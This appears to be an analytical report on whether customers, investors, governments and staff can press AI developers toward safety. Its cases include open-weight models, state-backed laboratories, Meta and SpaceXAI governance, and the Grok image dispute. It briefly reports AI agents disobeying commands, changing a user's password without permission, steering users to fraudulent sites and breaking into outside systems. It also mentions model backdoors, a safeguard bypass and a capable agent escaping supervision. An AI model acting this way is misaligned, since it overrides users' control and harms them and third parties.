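One major benefit of publishing weights is that outsiders can scrutinize the model. Casper and colleagues point to DeepSeek's R1, whose release enabled independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Researchers who have the weights can look inside the model, alter it and repeat another team's experiment on exactly the same version. If they use a closed service instead, they see only the model's answers, and the company can end their access.

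Published weights don't reveal what was in the training data. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* points out that having the weights also doesn't let anyone prove that a model has no backdoor, meaning hidden behavior that only a particular trigger sets off. Sequoia is a venture capital firm arguing for stronger American open models, so it has an interest in doubts about Chinese ones, but the technical point applies to open-weight models from any country.

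The other major benefit is independence from the developer. A hospital or a ministry can run an open-weight model on its own computers, train it on local records and keep those records under national law. It also can't be cut off by a supplier, which became a practical concern in June 2026 when US export controls briefly blocked overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Nobody could have blocked access to a model already running on a customer's own machines. The same irreversibility prevents a developer from recalling an unsafe model, but it would be inconsistent to count it only as a drawback.

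Published weights make users independent of the developer only for the version they already have, so users who want the next model still have a reason to care what the developer does. Sequoia Capital argues that Western companies have come to rely on each new Chinese release as a stronger base for their products, which would keep working but gradually fall behind if the releases stopped.

### Whether adopters choose the safer model

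If businesses can test open models themselves and switch between them cheaply, they could reward developers that take safety seriously. This is probably the best argument that commercial pressure does reach open-weight developers. The pressure would work without contracts or recalls, as long as companies compared models on safety before adopting one. A developer that wanted their business would then have a reason to make its next model safer.

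Companies and observers have rarely mentioned safety when explaining why Chinese models are adopted. Meinhardt and colleagues, writing in December 2025, named usage costs, performance on particular tasks and the ability to run a model on existing computers. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a Chinese commentary on European demand, reports that in 2026 Lindy cut its running costs by about 95% when it moved from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek-V4, and that the Estonian company Floxy saved about 92% with an older DeepSeek model. Siemens is building Qwen into its software for managing products from design onwards, which Huxiu attributes to lower costs and to keeping data within Europe.

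Huxiu also cites a Financial Times report that the loss of Fable 5 deeply affected how European companies think, even though the US government later reversed the measure. These companies evidently respond to risk, but the risk was to their own operations. A company that worries about losing its supplier has no particular reason to worry about a stranger using the same model to plan an attack. Huxiu quotes the economist Alicia García Herrero as saying that Europe cannot rely on Chinese open-weight models, and her concern was also dependence.

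Some American companies are drawn to models with published weights because they are legally allowed to train their own models on the outputs. Thinking Machines, a US laboratory, used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to help train its model Inkling. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit equivalent use of their models' outputs, according to Sequoia Capital.

Chae and colleagues compared each model's downloads with how much its documentation said about safety and governance, and found no meaningful relationship (R² below 0.01, meaning one explained less than 1% of the variation in the other). If adopters were choosing carefully on safety, one would expect the better-documented models to be at least somewhat more popular. This is weak evidence, though, because the comparison counts keywords rather than testing how the models behave, and many of the downloads are automated.

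This evidence does not prove that adopters ignore safety. A company may run its own tests and never mention them, and journalists who ask why a company switched supplier will naturally hear about price. The four-question test's question of whether adopters care therefore remains unanswered. An assessor could learn more by asking a few large adopters what criteria they used and whether they rejected any model on safety grounds.

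If every large company did choose models based on safety, however, a developer that had been careless about it would lose cloud customers and might take more care with its next model. But the unsafe model would still be on the hub and on other people's computers, and an attacker comparing models would want the one the companies had rejected.

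## Assessing state-backed and sovereign-funded developers

A developer that loses cloud customers over a careless release has to replace the lost revenue, and a government may be willing to supply it. "State backing" can describe a loose or a close connection to a government, and the protection it gives a developer depends on which it is. A province that offers cheap electricity to every data centre within its borders has little hold over any one developer and gives it little protection from customer pressure. A ministry that founded a laboratory and pays its staff has a strong hold over it and may protect it completely.

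### Ownership, subsidy, guarantee and direction

It helps to separate four ties between a developer and a state. Any of them can exist without the others.

| Tie | What the government does | Where an assessor can look | Effect on commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Holds shares, or founds and runs an institute | Share registers, founding documents, board lists | Gives the state votes, though customers and lenders may still matter |
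| Subsidy | Pays a set sum, or supplies power, chips or customers cheaply | Public budgets, grant notices, accounts | Lowers costs, but the developer can still run out of money |
| Guarantee | Covers losses or debts, or lets people expect that it will | Legal liabilities, past rescues, credit ratings | Weakens every threat to withdraw money |
| Direction | Tells the developer what to build or release | Orders, licences, conditions on grants | Can override customers and investors |

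Germany's savings banks had several of these ties in the 1990s. Local governments owned them, the state guaranteed their debts, and the law required them to serve the "common good" by giving households and local firms easy access to credit. In 2001 they lost the guarantee but kept their owners and their legal duty. They were profitable under public ownership, with an average pre-tax return on equity of 12.8%, against 12.1% for similar-sized commercial banks in continental Europe (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, 2010).

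### How a soft budget constraint weakens a threat

The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" to describe how socialist states kept loss-making state firms open by covering their losses. Managers who expect such a rescue behave differently long before they need it. Kornai, Maskin and Roland point out in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003) that economists now apply the idea to market economies too.

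Suppose customers threaten to cancel contracts worth L unless a developer delays a release to repair a safeguard, and the delay would cost c. The developer thinks there is a probability q that its backer would make up the lost contracts. It therefore expects to lose only (1 − q)L by refusing, and it gives way if

(1 − q)L > c

Suppose customers threaten to cancel contracts worth $100 million unless a developer delays a model's release, and the delay would cost $30 million. A developer without a backer would delay. A developer that sees an 80% chance of its backer covering the loss expects to lose only $20 million by refusing, so it releases the model on time, even if its customers care just as much and can leave just as easily.

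Investors also have less reason to monitor a developer that the government is likely to rescue. A lender who expects the government to repay the loan gains nothing by paying someone to read the developer's safety test results.

A fixed subsidy doesn't have the same effect. Half-price electricity lowers a developer's costs, but losing a contract still costs the developer its full value. The constraint becomes soft when support grows as the developer gets into trouble. A government could also promise to cover ordinary losses but not those that follow a safety failure. Then q would be zero for those losses, and customers would regain their leverage over safety. An assessor can therefore learn more from the conditions attached to the funding than from the amount.

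A government's public promise never to rescue a developer may not harden the developer's budget constraint. Once the government has spent billions on a laboratory, and jobs and national prestige depend on it, another payment can look better than closure. Managers who foresee this will discount the promise. Kornai and colleagues compare research on soft budget constraints with research on other commitment problems, where someone has a reason to make a promise today and a reason to break it later.

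### The removal of German bank guarantees

Germany's guarantee for its savings banks offers a rare chance to see what happens when a guarantee ends. Most guarantees begin in a crisis, which makes it hard to separate their effects from those of the crisis. The German guarantee ended in a calm period and for a legal reason. Private banks had complained that it gave the savings banks an unfair advantage, and in July 2001 the European authorities had it phased out under rules against state aid.

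Gropp and colleagues compared the savings banks' lending before and after that decision, using annual accounts from 1996 to 2006 for 87,702 business borrowers of 452 savings banks. They measured each borrower's safety with a Z-Score, which combines five accounting ratios, such as profits to assets, into one number that is higher for safer firms. They controlled for local income, competition between banks and the business climate.

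After the decision, the average borrower's Z-Score was 7.5% higher, and the average loan was 17.2% smaller. Borrowers paid 0.46 percentage points more in interest relative to government bonds, although they were safer than before. The banks had dropped their riskiest customers and charged the rest more. Banks that had taken more risk under the guarantee changed the most, as one would expect if the guarantee had encouraged the risk.

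To check whether all German banks had become more cautious at the time, Gropp and colleagues also looked at 877 other banks that had never had the guarantee. Measured by distance from insolvency, the savings banks became safer while the others became riskier. The version published in the *Review of Finance* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014) kept the conclusion that public guarantees may substantially encourage risk-taking.

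The evidence that investors caused the change is weaker. Bond buyers responded to the announcement, but only slightly. The interest they demanded from savings banks above the risk-free rate rose from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points, while the figure for other banks hardly changed. The savings banks also began to rely less on this kind of debt and more on insured deposits. Gropp and colleagues interpret this as a sign of stronger market discipline, but it also means that the banks moved towards the funders with the least reason to monitor them. A developer that lost its state support might do the same.

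Körner and Schnabel (2013) studied the same reform in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline* and reached the opposite conclusion, that the savings banks took more risk afterwards. They argue that the banks' funding costs rose because higher costs spread from the Landesbanken, the large regional public banks that the savings banks partly owned, and not because investors were watching more closely. In their account, the higher costs made the banks' future profits less valuable, so the banks had less to lose by taking risks.

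Fischer, Hainz and colleagues (2014), in *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*, found that the Landesbanken's borrowers were about as risky as those of other banks before July 2001. Afterwards the Landesbanken lent to riskier companies and charged them less, and the banks that expected the largest falls in their credit ratings changed the most. Fischer and colleagues attribute this to the four-year transition. The prospect of losing the guarantee immediately reduced the value of the banks' future business, but the banks could still issue guaranteed debt until July 2005, and they issued a great deal of it. By 2006 seven Landesbanken sponsored 8.4% of the global market in asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that often financed mortgage securities.

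It is hard to say which study of the savings banks is right. Gropp and colleagues have unusually detailed data on borrowers, but Fischer and colleagues note that savings banks fund themselves mainly with insured deposits, so losing the guarantee should have affected them less directly. Together, the studies are good evidence that guarantees change how much risk a firm takes, but much weaker evidence that removing one makes the firm safer, especially if the government announces the removal years ahead. A laboratory that knew its funding would end in four years might rush out models to find customers before then.

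A more basic limit of the analogy with AI is that a bank's unprotected creditors lose their own money when it makes bad loans, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on third parties. Ending a state guarantee would make a developer worry more about its revenue, but it would worry more about frontier risk only if its customers or investors were already worried about it.

The savings banks were also fairly small, with average assets of €1.8 billion. Gropp and colleagues count this as an advantage of their study, because people might have kept expecting the government to rescue a very large bank whatever the law said. A country's leading AI laboratory probably has more in common with a Landesbank than with a savings bank.

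### Government institutes

The clearest cases of state backing are laboratories that governments founded. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, is part of the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council. The institute released Falcon 40B in May 2023 under a licence that charged larger commercial users 10% of their revenue, but within days it dropped the royalty and switched to a standard permissive licence. Giving up its only charge so easily suggests that the institute doesn't depend much on revenue from those users. In February 2024 Abu Dhabi announced a foundation to promote the open models, with $300 million in funding.

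Under the four-question test, such an institute has almost no customers or investors who could pressure it, but it does depend on suppliers and staff. An institute in Abu Dhabi needs American chips and recruits much of its staff abroad, so a chip company or a group of researchers could in principle put pressure on it.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the city's government helped to set up in 2020, publishes the weights of its InternLM models. It has little need to please customers, but in July 2025 it still published a framework for managing frontier risks, together with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. Publishing the framework does not show that the laboratory follows it. No customer had to pressure the laboratory into publishing, so the motivation probably came from its researchers or the officials who fund it.

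### Private Chinese laboratories

Most of China's best-known developers are private companies with looser, more varied ties to the state. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, calls the country's approach "state-directed open AI". The support it documents is mostly subsidies. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half. Because Chinese consumers are reluctant to pay for software, the government also subsidises API access to models and pays for licences to use them.

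Cheap power helps anyone who trains or runs models in those provinces, but it doesn't save a company whose model nobody wants. The support for buyers is harder to classify. If customers can spend it with any developer, it may even strengthen competition, because a developer that loses customers also loses the government money they would have spent. If officials choose the developer, the government is effectively the customer. An assessor would need the terms of each scheme to know who chooses.

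Luong describes state direction in terms of broad aims. The State Council's AI+ Initiative of August 2025 sets targets for using AI in science, industry and public services, and the Communist Party sets limits on what developers may do. These are much less specific than telling a particular company which model to release. However, China also has binding rules on AI, which give officials a way to direct private companies as well. Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that government support has played a substantial part in the success of Chinese open-weight models but does not explain it alone.

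Small state shareholdings are common among AI developers. Z.ai began as a spin-off from Tsinghua, a public university, and in March 2025 alone it raised more than 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) from investors linked to the local governments of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. China Mobile, a state-owned company, invested in Moonshot's May 2026 round. These investors may be more patient than a private fund, particularly if a city hopes that the developer will open an office there. But having several minority shareholders from different cities doesn't guarantee that a developer will be rescued, since each can leave the rescue to the others.

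These companies also have to compete for money. MiniMax raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong, and Z.ai's shareholders sold heavily in response to Kimi K3. State support has not given Chinese developers as much computing power as their American competitors have. Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that China's main cloud providers invested less than $40 billion in 2025, while four American companies invested at least $350 billion. Another estimate puts Chinese spending at $98 billion, which would still leave a large gap. A developer that is short of chips needs either paying customers or investors who expect it to find them, so its budget constraint is probably fairly hard.

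Foreign suppliers have less influence over Z.ai than its need for chips suggests. The US Commerce Department put the company on its Entity List in January 2025, which restricts what American firms may sell to it. Suppliers that already can't sell to Z.ai can't pressure it by threatening to stop.

### Gulf money in American laboratories

Sovereign wealth funds invest state money, and several from the Gulf have bought stakes in American developers. Not every stake gives the state control. An assessor should find out whether the fund has voting rights and whether it wants a financial return, access to something else such as computing power or advanced models, or both.

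A state investor can own shares in a developer without funding it or having much influence over it. In March 2024 the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX agreed to sell about $884 million of its shares in Anthropic, including about $500 million to a company belonging to Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investor. The shares carried no votes, so the purchase gave Abu Dhabi a possible return but almost no influence. Anthropic did not depend on the money, which went to FTX's creditors.

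The Qatar Investment Authority, by contrast, supplied new money as one of many investors in the $13 billion round that Anthropic raised in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion. Anthropic did not give the size of Qatar's stake, but the round's investors together bought only about 7% of the company, so Qatar must have bought less than that in the round. MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor whose chairman was the UAE's national security adviser, joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion round in October 2024. By the same calculation, MGX bought at most about 4% of OpenAI in that round.

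A developer can depend on a state investor more than the investor's small stake suggests. In May 2025 OpenAI announced a plan for the Emirati company G42, a founding partner of MGX, to build a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi. Abu Dhabi would then host OpenAI's computers as well as invest in the company, so it could withdraw computing capacity as well as money. The plan also suggests that access is a motive for the investment, although MGX presumably wants a return too.

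In a message to staff that leaked in July 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it would be substantially harder to stay at the frontier without capital from the Middle East, and that he wanted narrow, purely financial investment. He also conceded that the prospect of more money in later rounds could give such investors some soft power. This is ordinary commercial pressure with a state as the investor, and the state could use it to ask for data centres or better safeguards. It is not known whether any Gulf fund has made safety a condition of its money.

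A fund may also back competitors. MGX took part in a $6 billion round for xAI in December 2024, as did funds from Qatar and Oman. An investor with stakes in both xAI and OpenAI loses less if one of them slows down to repair a safeguard, because the other may gain the customers it loses. The investor could therefore press both for caution at less risk to its returns, but it also has less reason to study either one closely.

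American laboratories might also have government guarantees. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal backstop for financing AI chips, then said that the company was not seeking one. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout, because other developers would replace any that failed. His reason is a good one as long as there are several developers to choose from. It would be less convincing if one company ran systems that the government relied on, and investors may already be allowing for that possibility.

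### Direction without ownership

The United States government took control of the release of a private company's model in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public that week as a limited version of the more capable Mythos, which it offered to only a few users because of fears about hacking. On 12 June the company said it had taken both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline to comply with a directive from the Trump administration, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026). The Associated Press called it the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models.

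The Commerce Department used an export control directive to order Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals inside and outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. According to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic cut off everyone instead of sorting its customers by nationality, though its older models stayed available. The government was apparently worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic complied, but it called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

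The Commerce Department lifted the restriction after less than three weeks, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

The government did this without owning Anthropic or covering its losses. It had legal authority over the company, and Anthropic could comply quickly because it ran the model on a service it controlled. Few customers could have forced a developer to withdraw its newest model within days of release, and none could have made it withdraw the model from everyone else. A developer that scores "none" for ownership, subsidy and guarantee may still be under strong state direction.

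The government's direction served a safety purpose here, at least in part, because the complaint was about a weak safeguard. But the order divided users by nationality, so an American with bad intentions could have kept access if Anthropic had found a way to separate its customers. A government's idea of national security overlaps with frontier risk but is not the same as it. An assessor should therefore record both what an order required and the reason officials gave for it.

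According to Huxiu, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned at the G7 summit that month, in front of President Trump and the heads of AI companies, that a power to switch models off overnight would harm both European customers and the companies. If European businesses move to models they can run themselves, the next American order will affect fewer users, and those businesses will be less able to put pressure on Anthropic.

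### A commercial race or a strategic one

State backing could make a developer more careful, because an institute with a secure budget can delay a model without endangering its funding. Banking economics partly supports this, because a government guarantee makes a bank's future more valuable, which gives the bank more to lose by taking risks. Gropp and colleagues treat this as a serious alternative to the view that guarantees encourage risk-taking, and say that only evidence can decide between them.

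A government may fund a laboratory because it wants to overtake another country. Luong, whose commission exists to advise Congress on competition with China, describes the United States and China as "locked in a contest" over AI that will shape the balance of power for decades. Her language is unsurprising given that role, but officials who believe it will not readily forgive a laboratory for falling behind. A director who expects to lose the whole budget after a slow year is under more pressure to release models than the director of a company that might lose a few contracts.

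Assessors would benefit from knowing why a backer has cut funding in the past. A government that has withdrawn money after an accident or a failed safety test may encourage care, while one that has done so only after disappointing benchmark results probably encourages speed.

The same four questions that apply to customers can therefore apply to a government, in its own row. The developer usually depends on the government's support, and officials can often see more than the public can. They can also stop paying, at least until they have invested so much that stopping would embarrass them. It is harder to establish what they want, and a developer may have several backers who want different things. Z.ai needs one row for the cities that hold its shares and another for the investors who trade them in Hong Kong. The cities may want jobs and the investors may want a better model than Moonshot's,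 but there is no sign yet that either group would give up much of what it wants for stronger safeguards.

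## Assessing firms with captive users and controlling owners

Like a government, a company with a large, profitable business can cover an AI developer's losses, in this case those of its own AI division. Meta pays for its models with money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026 and now runs it as SpaceXAI. It initially relied on its satellite internet service to cover the AI business's losses.

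An AI developer with captive users faces less pressure from customers, and one with a controlling owner and profits from another business faces less pressure from investors. A firm may have one kind of protection without the other, so an assessor should check for each.

### Users who did not choose the model

A simple condition shows when a captive user would leave. Suppose an app is worth V more to a person than the best alternative, and D is how much they dislike the company's conduct on AI. They leave only if

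D > V

V is often close to zero for a separate chatbot, because competitors offer much the same thing, but it is large for a messaging app. The app's users can also ignore the assistant, and doing so costs the company little because they still see the advertisements.

An average of 3.64 billion people a day used Meta's apps in September 2026, according to its quarterly results (Meta, 2026). Meta's founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in May 2025 that Meta AI, the assistant inside those apps, had reached one billion monthly users. Muse, a newer Meta product that requires a separate download, had 1.8 million daily users about a month after its release, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. Daily and monthly figures aren't directly comparable, and Muse was new, but a gap this large suggests that most of Meta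 AI's reach came from being built into Meta's existing apps.

Grok, SpaceXAI's model, reaches people through the social network X. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company listed its shares, describes X as a "foundational distribution and data engine" for its AI. Grok and X together had about 550 million monthly users at the end of March 2026, though the totals may include bots. About 117 million used Grok's AI features and roughly four in five didn't, so the audience a developer gains through captive distribution won't necessarily use its model.

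An assessor can judge how captive the users are by asking how many would keep using the assistant if the company removed it from the app and people had to install it themselves.

### Votes and profits from another business

Zuckerberg held 60.8% of Meta's votes on 1 April 2026, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026). He owns nearly all the shares that carry ten votes each. A shareholder proposal in the same document put his economic interest in the company at 14%.

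The shareholder proposal for one vote per share failed in May by 3.65 billion votes to 1.31 billion, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Zuckerberg's shares carry about 3.42 billion votes. If he cast all of them against the proposal, as Meta's board recommended, about 85% of the votes from other shareholders were in favour.

The same calculation gives a very different result for the proposals about AI. Excluding Zuckerberg's votes, only about 33% of votes supported a report on the risks of Meta's use of outside data in AI, and about 21% supported a data protection assessment of its chatbots, so both would still have failed. These proposals were mainly about privacy, so the votes are imperfect evidence of shareholders' views on frontier risk. But they suggest that if the founder's control ended, investors would gain power over Meta but would not necessarily use it for safety.

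Shareholders who are outvoted can still sell their shares. The proposal's sponsor wrote that alarm about AI spending had cut Meta's market value by $214 billion in October 2025. A year later, Meta's quarterly capital spending had nearly doubled, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Meta also plans to list non-voting shares from January 2027, according to *Meta gana 52.481 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (ABC Color, 2026). It could use them to raise money or pay staff without reducing Zuckerberg's share of the votes.

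Musk's control of SpaceX is stronger still. He held 85.1% of the votes before the company listed its shares in June 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Only holders of the share class he controls can remove him as chief executive or chairman. Shareholders objected in a letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), that Musk could lose his job only by voting against himself.

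A firm with a controlling owner still has to pay for computers. ABC Color reports that advertising brings in almost all of Meta's revenue. The AI division can draw on that revenue even if nobody pays for a model, so its budget constraint is soft. But the support has limits. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's operations brought in $32.79 billion in cash, and it spent $34.91 billion on capital projects. It still had $82.45 billion in cash and securities, but if capital spending exceeded operating cash for years, it would need lenders or new shareholders.

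A firm's source of money can change quickly, as SpaceX's case shows. Its AI segment lost $6.4 billion in 2025, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Semafor's adjusted figures show a $1.2 billion loss for the segment and a $7.1 billion profit for the Starlink satellite service. In the third quarter of 2026, the AI business made an operating profit of $431 million on revenue of $7.56 billion, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*.

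Much of that improvement came from renting computers to other AI companies, including Anthropic, which had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month. One unnamed customer, probably Anthropic according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, provided 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter. The AI business therefore depends less on Starlink than it did and more on a competitor that says it cares about safety. Anthropic could in principle make better safeguards on Grok a condition of its business, but there is no public sign that it has, and it may find it hard to leave because it needs so much computing power.

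### Google and Tencent

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, which earns most of its revenue from advertising. Google places AI-written answers above its search results, so people searching the web use its model without choosing it. In January 2026 Apple agreed to base a new version of its Siri assistant on Google's Gemini models, which will bring Gemini to iPhone owners who may not know they are using it.

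Those iPhone owners have little influence over Google, but Apple has a lot, because it can see how the model behaves, has a reputation to protect and could switch suppliers when the agreement allows. So when a model reaches people through another company's product, an assessor should apply the four questions to that company as well as to the users.

Google also sells Gemini to businesses through its cloud division, which had revenue of $17.7 billion in the last quarter of 2025. These customers chose Google and can move to Amazon or Microsoft. Google's staff have also influenced the company, though the effect didn't last. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It dropped that commitment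 in February 2025.

Tencent, a Chinese games and internet company, has captive users but no majority owner. Its messaging app WeChat has about 1.4 billion monthly users, who can add Tencent's assistant, Yuanbao, as a contact. The Dutch investment company Prosus owns a little under a quarter of the shares, and the founder, Ma Huateng, owns less than a tenth. Shareholders could outvote the management if enough of them agreed, but they would have to want something other than growth. Tencent also doesn't need their money to build models, because it has profits from games, advertising and payments. It depends most clearly on chips, the supply of which limited its capital spending in 2025.

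| Firm | How its model reaches people | Who controls the votes | What else pays for the AI | Who could hurt it by leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Zuckerberg, 60.8% | Advertising | Many advertisers together, leading researchers |
| SpaceXAI | X | Musk, 85.1% before the listing | Starlink, renting out computers | Anthropic and other computing customers |
| Google | Search, Android, Siri | Page and Brin, just over half | Advertising | Cloud customers, Apple, leading researchers |
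| Tencent | WeChat | No majority owner | Games, advertising, payments | Chip suppliers, large shareholders |

### The advertiser boycott of Facebook in 2020

Facebook is free to use, and its paying customers are advertisers. In June 2020 a group of American civil rights organisations, including the Anti-Defamation League and the NAACP, asked companies to stop advertising on Facebook for July because of how it handled hate speech. More than 1,000 companies and other organisations joined the campaign, called Stop Hate for Profit.

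Facebook's shares fell by about 8% on 26 June, when the consumer goods company Unilever said it would pause its US advertising there. That day Zuckerberg announced a broader ban on hateful content in advertisements, and labels for rule-breaking posts that Facebook kept up as newsworthy. This fits Baele and colleagues' finding that bank managers responded to unusually strong signals from the stock market.

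The boycott's effect on revenue was hard to see. Facebook took in $21.5 billion that quarter, 22% more than a year earlier. Revenue might have grown faster without the boycott, especially as the pandemic was moving spending online. But Facebook had more than nine million advertisers, and the top 100 had provided only 16% of its revenue in the previous quarter. Most advertisers were small businesses with few other ways to reach their customers so cheaply. Zuckerberg reportedly told staff that the boycotters would soon be back.

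Facebook did make further concessions. It agreed to outside audits, created a senior civil rights post and, in September, adopted common definitions of harmful content with an advertising industry group, the Global Alliance for Responsible Media. In October it banned Holocaust denial. The boycott probably hastened some of these changes, but a civil rights audit that began in 2018 had already recommended others, and a US election was approaching.

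Advertisers had a direct reason to care about hate speech, because their advertisements could appear next to it. They don't have that reason when someone uses a Meta model to plan an attack, because their advertisements won't appear next to the private conversation. An advertiser might never hear of the conversation, and its brand would suffer little if it did.

Advertisers would also find it harder to organise a boycott now. In August 2024, X sued the Global Alliance for Responsible Media over an allegedly illegal boycott, and the alliance's parent body closed it within days. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission approved a merger between two large advertising agencies on condition that they did not steer clients' spending away from publishers because of the publishers' political views.

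Legal action has cost Meta far more than the boycott did. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to about $18.59 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general over social media and teenagers' mental health.

### The Grok image dispute in early 2026

In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to edit any picture on the network with Grok. Many used the feature to make sexualised images of women without their consent, and some made such images of children. The dispute that followed tested nearly every channel of outside pressure on the company at once.

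| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January 2026 | Indian and French officials | India gave X 72 hours to act on the images, and French ministers reported them to prosecutors |
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Said it had contacted X urgently and would demand an explanation by 9 January |
| 7 January | A UK parliamentary committee | Stopped using X |
| 8 January | European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok |
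| **9 January** | **X** | **Limited image generation and editing by Grok's account on X to paying subscribers** |
| 9 January | Three US senators | Asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked access to Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation, which could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue |
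| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation |
| **14 January** | **X** | **Said Grok's account would stop editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for all users** |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened a formal investigation |

Regulators acted before both changes. The first change came on the day of Ofcom's deadline and a day after the European Commission's order. The second followed two national blocks and Ofcom's formal investigation, and came on the same day as California's announcement. This timing doesn't prove that regulators caused the changes, because complaints from users and women's groups came first and probably prompted the regulators to act.

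No advertiser boycott on the scale of 2020 followed. X had already lost many large advertisers after Musk bought it in 2022, so those with the strongest objections had less spending left to withdraw. Apple and Google kept both apps in their stores. They may have pressured X privately after the senators' letter, which came before the second change, though it is unclear whether it came before the first.

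The major card networks did not publicly cut X off either, even though people had to pay to use the feature on X after the first change. These companies can have a rapid effect when they act. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after a newspaper reported on videos of child abuse there, and within days the site took down most of its videos.

Total user numbers rose despite the protests. According to SpaceX, the number of people using Grok's AI features rose from 89 million a month at the end of December 2025 to 117 million at the end of March. X and Grok together gained about 30 million users. The figures don't show how many users left and were replaced, and some people may have come for the very feature that others were protesting about, but Musk would still have seen a growing business.

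The changes were also narrower than they looked. After the first change, people could still make the images for free in Grok's separate app. After the second, Reuters journalists found that Grok would still produce sexualised images of people, even when they told it that the people had not consented. To find out whether a product has changed, an assessor should test each way of reaching it instead of relying on the announcement.

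### The delay of Muse

These firms sometimes hold a product back. Zuckerberg wrote on 15 September 2026 that Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security. Muse is a personal agent, a program that operates apps on a user's behalf, as Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar* (2026) describes it, though some reports called it a model. His post came days after Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development, and after a summer when agents from Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into outside systems.

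Zuckerberg argued that developers don't need outside pressure to slow down. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he thinks people will reject agents that don't do what they want, so any laboratory that neglects this will fall behind. He also thinks developers face heavy liability if their models cause harm. He said he agreed with Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that market pressure would hold companies accountable.

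The delay itself seems real. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, told The Indian Express that Meta could have released a version of the agent around April. In tests with employees, the agent had occasionally disobeyed commands or led people to buy from fraudulent websites. Meta kept working on it and released it about five months later, on 8 September.

Accounts differ on how the delay ended. Three people with knowledge of an August meeting told The Indian Express that Zuckerberg feared losing ground to Instinct, a 14-person startup with a popular agent, and that he said Muse was ready despite the risks. Two of them said his deputies knew of recent safety problems, including a test in which Muse changed a user's password without permission. Meta denies that pressure from Instinct drove the release and points to the delay as evidence of its care.

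If the three people are right, competition for users gave Meta a reason to start fixing the agent and later a reason to stop. Zuckerberg could have waited longer without risking his job or the company, because he held a majority of the votes and Meta had its advertising profits.

### Harms that commercial pressure can still affect

Zuckerberg's argument is strongest for harm to the person using the product. Someone whose agent changes their password will notice, and if they downloaded the agent separately, they can easily delete it. Muse's users can therefore discipline Meta over fraud, privacy and disobedience more easily than users of the assistant inside WhatsApp, even if both products run on the same model.

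Whether commercial pressure curbs harm to people who aren't customers depends more on who finds out. The women in the Grok images had no contract with SpaceXAI to cancel, and many of the people making the images were satisfied customers. Advertisers, app stores and card networks can act for victims like these when the harm is public and embarrassing, as Visa and Mastercard did in 2020. But each can also wait for another to act first.

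Misuse that leads to large-scale harm is harder still, because the attacker is again a satisfied user, the victims have no dealings with the developer, and there may be no public evidence until the harm is done. Loss of control is a little different, because small acts of disobedience by an agent may alert the developer to a larger problem. Customers would reward a developer for fixing disobedience they can see, but they could not reward it for fixing a failure that appears only when a much more capable agent has a chance to escape supervision.

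For these harms, large business customers and staff are the channels most worth checking. A bank that buys Gemini through Google's cloud can ask for test results and write conditions into its contract. Staff at Meta have uneven bargaining power. The company cut its workforce by 15% in the year to September 2026, after offering some AI researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. A few dozen of those researchers could probably delay a model by threatening to leave, but most other employees could not.

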